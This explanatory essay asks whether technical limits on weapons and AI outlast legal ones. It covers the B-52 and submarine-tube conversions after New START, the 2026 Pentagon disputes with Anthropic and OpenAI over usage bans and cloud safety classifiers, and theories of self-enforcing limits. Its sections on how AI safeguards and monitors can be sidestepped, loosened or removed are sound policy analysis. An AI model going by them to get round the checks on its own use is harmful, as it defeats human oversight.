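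Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said that the change "would cost a great deal of money" and could interrupt work to keep the old bombers flying. He gave no figure, so the estimate from the Air Force, which would do the work, is the better guide to the cost of putting the parts back.

Smith has a stronger case if the purpose is to have 30 more bombers armed with nuclear weapons. The only type of nuclear weapon the B-52 now carries is a cruise missile from the early 1980s. Each bomber can carry up to 20 of them, and the Air Force has roughly 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* (2026). The 46 bombers that never lost their nuclear role can already carry 920, more than the entire stockpile. Restoring the other 30 to a nuclear role would spread the same missiles over more aircraft.

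The Air Force plans to buy 1,087 new cruise missiles for at least $18.3 billion, excluding warheads. That is about $17 million per missile, including development, or more than three times the estimate for restoring all 30 bombers. Congress evidently saw the missiles and the reconversion as connected. The defense act that permitted the reconversion also required the Air Force to report on the cost of buying a third more of the missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Bombers* (2026).

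Even simple work on the bombers could take years. Bills in Congress in 2024 would have required the conversions to start within a month of the treaty's end, with an estimated finish in 2029. Knight thought the Air Force could meet that timetable by doing the work during planned depot maintenance. Erik Quigley, the general in charge of bomber programs, pointed out that the service usually sets its depot schedule two years ahead. The B-52s also have to go in for new engines and radars. Most of the three years would therefore be spent waiting for a place in the depot, and a president who wanted the bombers sooner could order the Air Force to schedule them first.

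Even if the United States can convert the bombers back, Russia can still benefit if the work takes many months. It would have time to respond, perhaps by putting more warheads on its own missiles, but only if someone detects the work. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The pair of prominent antennas on the rear fuselage of nuclear-capable B-52s is still a clue visible from outside.

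### Waiting for an order

In the defense act for fiscal 2025, passed before New START expired, Congress allowed the Air Force to restore the bombers' nuclear role once the treaty ended, but did not require it to. Soon after the expiry, Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers, told TWZ that it could make the whole B-52 fleet nuclear-capable "if directed by the President."

There is no public sign that the president has given that direction. Gebara's statement to Congress in April described the B-52's new engines, radar and communications but did not mention reconversion. At the end of July the Congressional Research Service still put the number of nuclear-capable B-52s at 46, but that figure came from a 2022 State Department fact sheet, the latest available. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a reconverted bomber or a reopened tube. The lack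 of reports is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because Global Strike Command declines to discuss its force posture and the treaty's data exchanges have ended.

If the bombers are indeed unchanged, inertia explains it. New START expired on a fixed date without anyone having to decide to end it, because the two governments had agreed on nothing to replace it. But the inhibitor plates stay on until someone orders technicians to remove them, as supporters of technical limits would predict.

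The case is a much weaker test of what happens when the owner wants to remove the limit. The pressure to reconvert came mainly from Congress and from a commission it had set up, which in 2023 urged the government to restore the B-52s and open the submarine tubes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*. Smith said in 2024 that the Defense Department was "not interested in doing this." The alterations have so far outlasted the treaty by ten months, but perhaps no one with the power to reverse them has tried.

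The B-1B bomber's conversion is older and has lasted longer. The Air Force built the B-1B to carry both nuclear and conventional weapons, and converted it to conventional missions in the 1990s under an earlier treaty, START I. About three decades later, the House passed a defense bill for fiscal 2027 that would require the Air Force to report on whether restoring the B-1B's nuclear capability is feasible. For the B-52, Congress had asked mainly about cost. Nuclear-trained crews and maintainers are harder to replace than a switch, and the difference may be partly due to how long the B-1B has gone without them.

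### Reopening the submarine tubes

In July 2025, Congress voted money to reopen the submarine tubes. U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20008* (2025) provided $62 million to convert Ohio-class tubes "to accept additional missiles." The Navy could not commit the money before March 1, 2026, a few weeks after New START was due to expire. Congress thus arranged to pay for removing the technical limit once the legal one had ended.

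Congress did not specify how many tubes the money should cover. If it covers all 56, each will cost about $1.1 million, about seven times the estimate for a bomber. The cost per tube will be higher if the money covers fewer tubes or the Navy later needs more funding. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a briefing on the Navy's progress, so the Navy had either not finished the work or not reported its completion to the senators.

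The Navy would also need missiles for the reopened tubes. Vice Admiral Wolfe (2026), who directs the Navy's submarine missile programs, told Congress in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* that making more of the current Trident missiles "is not practical," because some parts are obsolete and the industrial base is weak. The Navy does not expect to field the next version until 2039. Until then, the missiles would have to come from its existing stock, which it also needs for test flights and for the submarines that will replace the Ohio class.

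The tubes will also go out of service with the Ohio-class submarines, which will reach the end of their planned service lives at about one a year between 2027 and 2040. For the same money, reopening a tube in 2028 would give the Navy two years of use on a submarine that retires in 2030 and twelve on one that retires in 2040. A reversible alteration can therefore become permanent if the Navy delays reversing it until the submarine retires.

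### Sixteen tubes

The hulls of the replacement submarines, the Columbia class, limit each boat to 16 tubes. The Navy plans at least 12 boats, which would give it at least 192 tubes. The Ohio class had 336 as built and has 280 in use today. Howard (2026), a Navy officer who thinks 12 boats are too few, calculates a 43 percent cut from the original 336 and writes in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* that "hull geometry locks in that cut for half a century." The cut from the 280 tubes in use is 31 percent.

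A Columbia-class submarine has no sealed tubes that a president could order reopened, so the Navy would have to build more submarines to restore the missing tubes. Getting back to 336 tubes would take 21 boats, nine more than the Navy plans. At the current estimate of $146 billion for the class, a boat costs about $12 billion, so nine more would cost roughly $110 billion. The Navy plans to order one a year from 2026 to 2035, and at that rate the ninth additional order would come in 2044. In April 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department was considering three more boats, but 15 boats would have 240 tubes, fewer than the Ohio class has in use.

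The alterations to the bombers and the Ohio-class tubes outlived the treaty, but to an owner who wants them gone they are a delay and a bill. The size of both depends on how much the owner has to rebuild:

| Limit | What reversal takes | Cost per bomber or tube | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 converted B-52s | Refitting a switch, connectors and wiring | About $150,000 | About three years for all 30, on the 2024 proposal |
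| 56 sealed Ohio-class tubes | Replacing internal parts and unsealing the tubes | About $1.1 million, if $62 million covers all 56 | No public timetable |
| 144 tubes fewer on the Columbia class than on the original Ohio class | Building nine more submarines | About $760 million | Last order in 2044, at one a year |

The last cost is the price of a whole submarine divided by its 16 tubes, so it includes the reactor and hull. It is nearly 700 times the cost of reopening an old tube.

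Governments rarely build weapons in order to bind themselves, even though construction looks like the best way to bind a future government. The Navy settled on 16 tubes largely to hold down costs while meeting the military's stated needs at the time. A state that used construction as a limit would have to accept a less capable weapon years before it knew whether it would regret the choice. It would also be stuck with that weapon if its rival broke the agreement, whereas the United States could restore its B-52s.

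### More warheads without more tubes

A limit on tubes does not limit warheads, and the treaty was often the only restraint on them. In 2022 the United States had 981 warheads on 220 deployed Trident missiles, or about four and a half each. According to the Arms Control Association, a Trident can carry up to eight. Loading every deployed missile to that maximum would add 779 warheads without reopening any tubes, although a heavier load shortens a missile's range. By comparison, reopening the four sealed tubes on each of the 12 submarines normally available for service and filling them at the average load would add only about 214 warheads and require 48 more missiles.

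The land-based force could also grow. The Air Force originally put three warheads on each Minuteman III missile but now deploys each with one. It also keeps 50 empty silos ready for use. Global Strike Command says it can load more warheads if the president orders it, though some of the missiles would first need new equipment to release several warheads at separate targets. Filling the empty silos would mainly require 50 missiles.

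The smaller Columbia fleet leaves this route open too. With eight warheads on every missile, its 192 tubes could hold 1,536 warheads, over 500 more than the United States had deployed on submarines in 2022.

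## Can a supplier's software hold a limit that the military buyer wants removed?

The US military altered its own bombers and submarines under New START, so it needs no outsider's consent to change them back. But advanced AI usually comes from a private company that trains the model, sometimes runs it on servers it controls, and sells the Pentagon access to it. A safeguard in such a service could restrain the Pentagon much as Apple's signing key kept the FBI out of a locked iPhone. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted one AI supplier over its limits on how its AI could be used, and signed a deal with another. Only the second supplier had kept the technical means to block a use it had forbidden.

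### From a memo to a blacklist

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes of military AI tools. Few of the terms were public until The Intercept sued and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that many of the papers are heavily redacted.

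Anthropic was already supplying the military with Claude Gov, a version of its Claude model, through other companies' platforms. The fullest account of what followed is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the lawsuit that ended this stage of the dispute. Anthropic's usage policy let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

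In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In his AI strategy memo, he gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services and told it to use models without usage constraints.

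Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage by adversaries. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

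Amodei publicly refused on February 26. About an hour before the deadline the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal determination followed on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

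OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27 and described it publicly the next day. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and many users were deleting ChatGPT. On March 2, OpenAI announced added language ruling out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The company also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. Tillipman attributes the amendment to the backlash rather than to any formal legal review. She also notes that the new text forbids only "intentional" surveillance, which might not cover information about Americans that turns up as a by-product of another task.

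### Readiness, command and layers

Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that legislators did not foresee, so a promise to obey existing laws would not fully cover them. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

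Hegseth and Trump presented the dispute as a question of who commands the military. On this view, a company that can forbid a lawful operation has taken over part of the job voters gave the president. Officials also denied wanting the forbidden uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

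If that was true, the two bans would have restricted the Pentagon very little in 2026. They would have mattered if this administration or a later one changed its mind, so the two sides were in effect arguing about durability.

The Pentagon also objected to the limits on practical grounds. Michael told the court that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. No commander facing incoming missiles would want to make that call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, similarly objected to suppliers reserving control over lawful military uses of a product on which missions depend. It granted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

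OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three limits: no use for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores. The company argued that it could protect its limits better than its rivals could, because other labs had relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI would run its models only in the cloud, behind safety software that it controlled. Security-cleared employees would be involved, and the contract cited existing law.

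Katrina Mulligan, who heads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had not asked the company to change how its models behave. She said officials told OpenAI to "refuse whatever requests you want" as long as the company did not try to govern operations through usage policies (quoted in Glover, 2026, *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*). She added that technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses.

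### A ban without a lock, and a lock without a ban

The two companies had similar aims but enforced them in nearly opposite ways.

| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On systems of the Pentagon or its contractors | In the cloud, behind software that OpenAI runs |
| What the contract permits | Uses allowed by a policy with two explicit bans | All lawful purposes, with references to current law and policy |
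| Whether the supplier can see how the military uses it | No | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
| Whether the supplier can block a use after delivery | No | Yes, by OpenAI's account |

The court found that Anthropic's usage policy was "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce technically. Anthropic trains its models to behave in certain ways, but once it has delivered a model to the Pentagon, it cannot read the military's prompts, alter the model, or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot stop anything.

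This undercuts the Pentagon's official reason for the designation. In a March 2 memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The government did not explain how the company could do so. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can update it only by training a replacement. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test that replacement before anyone uses it. By August the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had secret access.

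OpenAI kept more of the power that Michael feared. Its safety stack includes classifiers, which are smaller models that read requests and answers and can flag or block them. OpenAI says it can update these classifiers and has "full discretion" over the stack. It could therefore at least try to stop a use in the middle of an operation.

The Pentagon accepted this from one company while punishing another for a clause in a contract. Tillipman suggests that it did so because OpenAI's terms left the government to interpret the law and appeared to remove the risk of a shutdown in mid-operation. The first reason is more convincing, since a cloud service that can refuse requests does not remove that risk. Mulligan's account suggests another reason. Hegseth objected more to a company claiming the right to tell the military what it may do than to any particular inconvenience. A company that writes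 a ban into a contract claims that right, whereas a refusal is a property of the product, which the Pentagon can test before buying and compare with what competitors offer.

A supplier can also loosen its model's refusals when a customer complains. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. Few people would object to helping a public health agency, but the refusals still depended on the supplier's willingness to keep them.

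### What has to run on the weapon

OpenAI's boldest technical claim was that its cloud deployment could not power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model that runs on the weapon itself (edge deployment).

The claim has a sound basis. An enemy can jam a drone's connection to a distant server, and a weapon that needs the connection then stops working. Delay is also a problem, because a drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers about 28 meters each second. If a large model on a server takes two seconds to reply, the drone flies about 56 meters in that time. Software on board has to recognize a moving target and steer toward it in the last moments of an attack.

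The supplier's software does not have to be a large language model. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that drones of the kind used in Ukraine often carry a small vision model on a cheap Raspberry Pi computer. The small model interprets the camera feed in a split second, and larger models elsewhere can do everything else.

Much of the work that leads to an attack happens earlier and can tolerate a delay. A remote model can sift satellite images and intercepted messages, propose targets, rank them and assign a weapon to each. This is already close to current practice. According to a *Washington Post* report that Tillipman cites, Claude was proposing targets for the campaign in Iran through Maven Smart System, a military platform made by Palantir.

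The Bumblebee is an AI-powered drone used in Ukraine. A person selects a target, and the drone can then carry out the rest of the attack by itself, including the final strike. If a remote model selected the target instead, the whole system would be autonomous even though no advanced model was on the drone. To strike a building or a parked missile launcher, the weapon might need only the target's coordinates.

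Anthropic rejected OpenAI's distinction between cloud and edge because the two aren't clearly separated. A report in *The Atlantic*, quoted by Transformer, describes the boundary as "less a wall and more of a gradient," because armies link drones to data centers through networks and want to use the best models for as long as the link lasts.

Suppose the military asked a supplier's cloud model to assign targets to the 1,000 drones. The supplier could refuse, but once the drones had received the target list, the supplier could do nothing more, because the drones could finish the attack even after losing contact with every server. The safeguard therefore has to detect a forbidden use from the request for a plan, which may look much like a request to plan an exercise.

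OpenAI's classifiers would have trouble enforcing the hardest requirement, that a person review the model's choice of target before a strike. A source told *The Verge*, in remarks that Transformer repeats, that a classifier cannot confirm whether this review took place. The classifier has access only to what passes through the model, not to what happens in the command post. A supplier could partly solve this problem by requiring a signed approval with each targeting request, as the drones in version B do before releasing a weapon. OpenAI's public description of its safeguards mentions no such requirement.

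The contract does not clearly fill the gap. It bars the military from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, but Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot. OpenAI says the contract fixes these laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon cannot loosen the terms by rewriting the directive. The published passage does cite the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, though in a sentence about testing. But fixing the directive does not make it any stricter than it was on that date.

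OpenAI was therefore right that cloud-only deployment keeps its model from flying a drone after the link fails. It went too far when it said it was confident that the military could not use its models to power autonomous weapons.

### If the safety stack refuses a lawful order

Tillipman thinks the safety stack may nevertheless be the most meaningful protection in OpenAI's agreement. Software can stop a use as it happens, whereas remedies for breach of a federal contract come late. Under the standard procurement rules, a supplier that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and file a claim. If it wins, months or years later, it usually gets money.

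The AI agreements may offer less than that. The Pentagon appears to have signed many of them as "other transactions," which are flexible deals outside the standard rules. The statutory process for contract disputes does not apply to these, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. A developer whose model reaches the military inside another company's product may have no direct agreement with the Pentagon about that use.

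A supplier can end the contract if the government breaks it, as OpenAI says it could. But by then the government will already have used the system in the forbidden way, and it may not let the supplier leave. According to another *Washington Post* report cited by Tillipman, if Anthropic ordered the military to stop using Claude, the administration was prepared to use "government powers" to keep the system until it had a replacement.

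The contract between OpenAI and the Pentagon doesn't make clear what happens if OpenAI's software blocks a use that the contract permits. It allows all lawful purposes but also gives OpenAI full discretion over the safety stack, so each side can cite a term in its favor. Tillipman reads Hegseth's January memo as a sign of how the Pentagon would respond, because the memo's demand for models without usage constraints can cover technical refusals as well as contract clauses. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a clause that would forbid AI systems to refuse requests because of a supplier's own discretionary policies. If such a clause became standard, a supplier could breach its contract when its safeguards worked as designed.

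When the software refuses a request, the limit holds, because the military does not get its answer. The contract matters over the following weeks, when the Pentagon can demand a change, withhold business or look for another supplier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them."

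The contract papers released in September suggest the annoyance was real. One document contained a request for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates," according to The Intercept (2026). OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said that the document was a Pentagon draft, that the company had rejected the phrase and that the final agreement omitted it.

The Intercept had requested only final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received is labeled a draft. According to 凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site that summarized the story, another document records that OpenAI accepted this version of the contract on February 6. A government lawyer confirmed that the document with the phrase was the executed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no current contract with OpenAI, but that does not establish what the two sides signed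 in February.

In either version, the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals at some point, which is hard to reconcile with Mulligan's statement that the Pentagon had not asked OpenAI to change its models' behavior. If Evans is right, OpenAI refused this request and kept the business. That would be the best evidence in the dispute that a supplier can keep a technical limit in place when its customer wants it loosened.

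### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She struck down the designation under one of the two laws, the government-wide ban, and the order to contractors. She also noted that the government was still discussing cooperation with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model, which made little sense if officials believed the company might sabotage its products.

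The case under the second law went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation during an active military conflict. At the argument in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On September 25, Katsas and Rao upheld the designation, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

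On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued in November that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. The court appears to have made no decision by early December, so the second designation still stands.

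Neither case can put Anthropic's limits back into military use. Even Lin, who ruled for the company on nearly everything, wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice." The courts are deciding how severely the government may punish a supplier that refuses its terms. Their answer affects how durable such limits are, because Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and other suppliers will take that figure into account. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

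### Counting the people who could end it

In a cloud deployment, the supplier owns the system. The Pentagon is a customer and cannot remove the limit itself, though as a government body it has powers that ordinary customers lack.

The supplier's leaders are therefore the first people who could end the safeguard. OpenAI has "full discretion" over its safety stack, so it can loosen the stack as well as tighten it, and its public account mentions no outside body that would have to agree. The chief executive or a deputy could order a classifier removed, and a few engineers could do it. Leaders can also respond to pressure from staff, as the March amendment showed. But when Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware work, resigned over the Pentagon deal on March 7, the deal's terms did not visibly change.

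The Pentagon can also buy from another supplier if one senior official decides to and one rival is willing to sell. Altman told employees that at least one other company, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

Replacing Anthropic took months. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the military to remove the company's products within 180 days, by September 1. On September 10, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would move by the end of the month. The work on Maven had moved months earlier. Michael also said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), but he had an incentive to present the change as a success.

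If the Pentagon kept to that schedule, it needed about seven months to remove a supplier whose model had been deeply embedded in its systems. The next replacement should be quicker. Michael called relying on one company's model a mistake and said his main aim was to have several.

A limit is less durable when the military can choose among several suppliers. Suppose each of four companies has an independent 80 percent chance of keeping a particular limit under pressure. The chance that all four keep it is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, and the Pentagon needs only one to give way. These figures are invented, and the companies surely watch one another. That could make the limit even less durable, because a supplier that sees a rival take over the business of a company that refused has a reason to give way too. A statute would avoid this problem because it would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier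 it used, whereas a contract binds only the parties that signed it.

The replacement models may still come with limits. OpenAI's have the safety stack, and the other companies' terms for supplying classified networks are mostly not public. It is therefore not known whether the Pentagon now has a model it can use for everything Anthropic prohibited.

Finally, the state can compel a supplier. The Defense Production Act would have been easy to use against Claude Gov, at least in engineering terms, because the two bans were words in an agreement and the Pentagon's contractors already had the model. Using it against OpenAI's stack would take more cooperation. Someone would have to switch off the classifiers, and if the model itself refused, someone with its weights would have to retrain it. The government could seek a court order for this work, as it did with Apple, but the company could contest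 the order while the software kept enforcing the limits. Hegseth chose the blacklist instead, so this was not tested.

The government can also stop an AI company's sales quickly, without a vote in Congress. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1, as *Lawfare* recounted in October. The order did not remove a safeguard from either model, but a supplier considering whether to resist the Pentagon now knows that another department can interrupt its business for nearly three weeks.

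### Drones, launchers and satellites

Other suppliers have imposed technical limits on their customers, with varied results. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for consumer drones, for years programmed its drones not to fly near airports and other sensitive sites. In January 2025 it replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. The company chose to do this itself and made the change through a software update. Federal law had never required the blocks, and the rules against flying near airports remained in force, so in this case the legal limit outlasted the technical one.

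One government has imposed a technical limit on another's weapons. Before sending HIMARS rocket launchers to Ukraine in 2022, the United States secretly altered them so that they could not fire long-range missiles, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that December. Ukraine repeatedly asked for such missiles. It first fired them in October 2023, about 16 months after the first launchers arrived, because President Biden had decided to supply them. No law changed to impose the limit or to lift it, and there is no public sign that Ukraine ever defeated the alteration by itself.

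Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, was harder for a military customer to overrule. In September 2022, Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to Russian-occupied Crimea for an attack by sea drones on the Russian fleet. Musk refused, and no legislature or court took part in the decision. He later said that agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major act of war. According to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, the drones were already on their way, so Musk must have decided within hours.

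Ukraine was fighting for its survival and wanted SpaceX's limit removed at least as much as the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's removed. But it had no comparable satellite network to switch to, and its courts had no power over SpaceX, an American company. The Pentagon had contracts with three other AI companies, all subject to American law.

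## Do limits last without people willing to defend them?

The lock on the San Bernardino iPhone held for months partly because Apple was willing to fight in court. The War Powers deadline failed in 2011 partly because Congress would not cut off money for the Libya campaign. Some political scientists and legal scholars think that neither a statute nor a program binds someone who commands an army, and that any limit on a ruler lasts only while enough people would resist its removal. If they are right, counting only the people who must agree to remove a limit leaves out a larger group, the people who must carry out the removal or put up with it.

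The skeptical half of this view is old. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that a sovereign who can repeal the laws is not subject to them, because a person bound only to himself is not bound. James Madison, the main designer of the US Constitution, feared that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers." He predicted in a 1788 letter that if a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government, no written prohibition would stop them from suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's imprisonment in court.

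Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why powerful people obey constitutions. Lawyers usually answer that courts make them, but Levinson argues that this leaves unexplained why, in another scholar's words, "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels."

Madison's remedy was to give power to people who would want to defend the limit. Levinson finds two conditions in this plan. The people with power must have an interest in upholding the rule, and the arrangement that gives them power must itself be hard to change. Some of the five officials who approve strikes by the 1,000 drones meet the first condition better than others. A committee chair from the opposition party has a reason to refuse a doubtful strike, but an inspector whom the president can replace has a reason to approve it.

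Madison never explained why the second condition would hold. Levinson tentatively answers that procedures and institutions become entrenched more easily than particular policies. That is plausible, since a party in power can't be sure whom a procedure will favor after the next election. In a reply, Josh Chafetz argued that interests are only part of the explanation, because some people also feel morally obliged to abide by what their community has decided.

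### A game with two factions

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, explains how a limit can hold without an outside enforcer. In his model, citizens can stop a ruler only by acting together, and each group fears acting alone.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A ruler wants to use armed drones without the three required approvals. Farmers and merchants will each lose 3 if he isn't stopped. A group that resists loses 1, through lost income and the risk of arrest, and resistance succeeds only if both groups join. The farmers' result comes first in each cell.

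| | Merchants resist | Merchants stay home |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers resist | Ruler fails: −1, −1 | Ruler succeeds: −4, −3 |
| Farmers stay home | Ruler succeeds: −3, −4 | Ruler succeeds: −3, −3 |

If the merchants resist, the farmers do better by joining them (−1 instead of −3). If the merchants stay home, the farmers do better by staying home too (−3 instead of −4). Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each group expects of the other. A ruler who expects both groups to resist respects the limit out of self-interest, so neither group has to act. Political scientists call such a limit self-enforcing. The ruler will break a limit with the same wording if he expects both groups to stay home.

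The farmers don't need to be certain that the merchants will resist. If *p* is the chance that they will, the farmers expect −*p* − 4(1 − *p*) from resisting and −3 from staying home, so the farmers should resist when *p* is more than one in three.

A clear public rule raises *p*. If the rule requires three signatures and the ruler has two, the farmers can be fairly sure that the merchants also see a breach. If it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," as the Pentagon's directive does, the farmers may see a breach but think there is only a one-in-four chance that the merchants agree. They then stay home, even though both groups would have been better off resisting. Precise wording therefore helps people act together, in addition to leaving lawyers less room for reinterpretation.

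Hadfield and Weingast, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend this reasoning to law in general. In their model, ordinary people punish offenders, for instance by refusing to cooperate with them. The model does not assume a central authority that does the punishing, or people who are naturally inclined to obey. Ordinary people need a shared standard of what deserves punishment, and Hadfield and Weingast find that this standard works only if it has certain qualities, including clarity, stability and openness, which a secret rule lacks however well it is drafted.

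The harder case is a ruler who targets only one group. Suppose he uses the drones only against the merchants. The farmers lose nothing by staying home and lose 1 if they help, and the merchants can't win alone. The farmers have a selfish reason to help only if they expect to need the merchants later. With mutual aid, a group that becomes the target loses 1 instead of 3, so it is 2 better off. If the farmers look only one round ahead, they should help if they think they will more likely than not be the next target. The ruler can lower that estimate by promising to leave them alone, or he can pay them to stay out of it.

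### England after 1688

Weingast applied his model to England's Glorious Revolution. King Charles II had moved against one of the country's two main political factions, the Whigs, with support from the other, the Tories. His successor, James II, turned on the Tories as well, which gave both factions a reason to resist him. Leaders from both sides invited the Dutch prince William of Orange to invade in 1688. James had the larger army, but John Churchill and other senior officers deserted to William, and James fled to France.

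Parliament then listed things a king must not do, including keeping a standing army in peacetime without its consent. The list gave the factions a common standard for recognizing the next breach. Parliament also authorized military discipline through laws that each lasted only about a year. Without renewal, officers would lose their legal power to court-martial mutineers and deserters in peacetime.

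The economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that these limits made the Crown stronger. Kings at war had often repudiated their debts and seized property, so people with money were reluctant to lend or invest. Lenders had more reason to trust the Crown once Parliament could restrain it. The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. According to the Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power*, North and Weingast showed that constraining the Crown made England powerful enough to win its wars with France.

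This summary overstates the financial evidence. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that interest rates on British government debt stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the revolution, so lenders were slow to be convinced. The political result is harder to dispute, because no later monarch recovered the powers James had claimed.

Most written limits do much worse. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimated that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of 16 years. The US Constitution is an exception, but Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, concluded that it had become self-enforcing by about 1800 on every issue except slavery, over which the country later went to war. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, add that a lasting constitution has to lower the stakes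 of politics for the powerful as well as ordinary citizens. For example, a president who expects to go to prison after losing office has more reason to break a limit on force than one who expects to retire.

### Binding oneself and being bound by others

Writers on constitutions often compare them to the ropes of Ulysses, the Greek hero who had himself tied to his ship's mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering toward them. The ropes alone would not have saved him, because an obedient crew that could hear him would have untied him when he asked. He also told his crew to plug their ears with wax and to tie him tighter if he begged for release.

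The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up an option can strengthen a negotiator, as when an army burns the bridge behind it to convince the enemy that it won't retreat. Elsewhere he discussed people who want protection from their own later choices, such as a drinker who gives a friend the car keys at the start of an evening. Unlike the burned bridge, this limit depends on another person, because the friend has to refuse to give the keys back.

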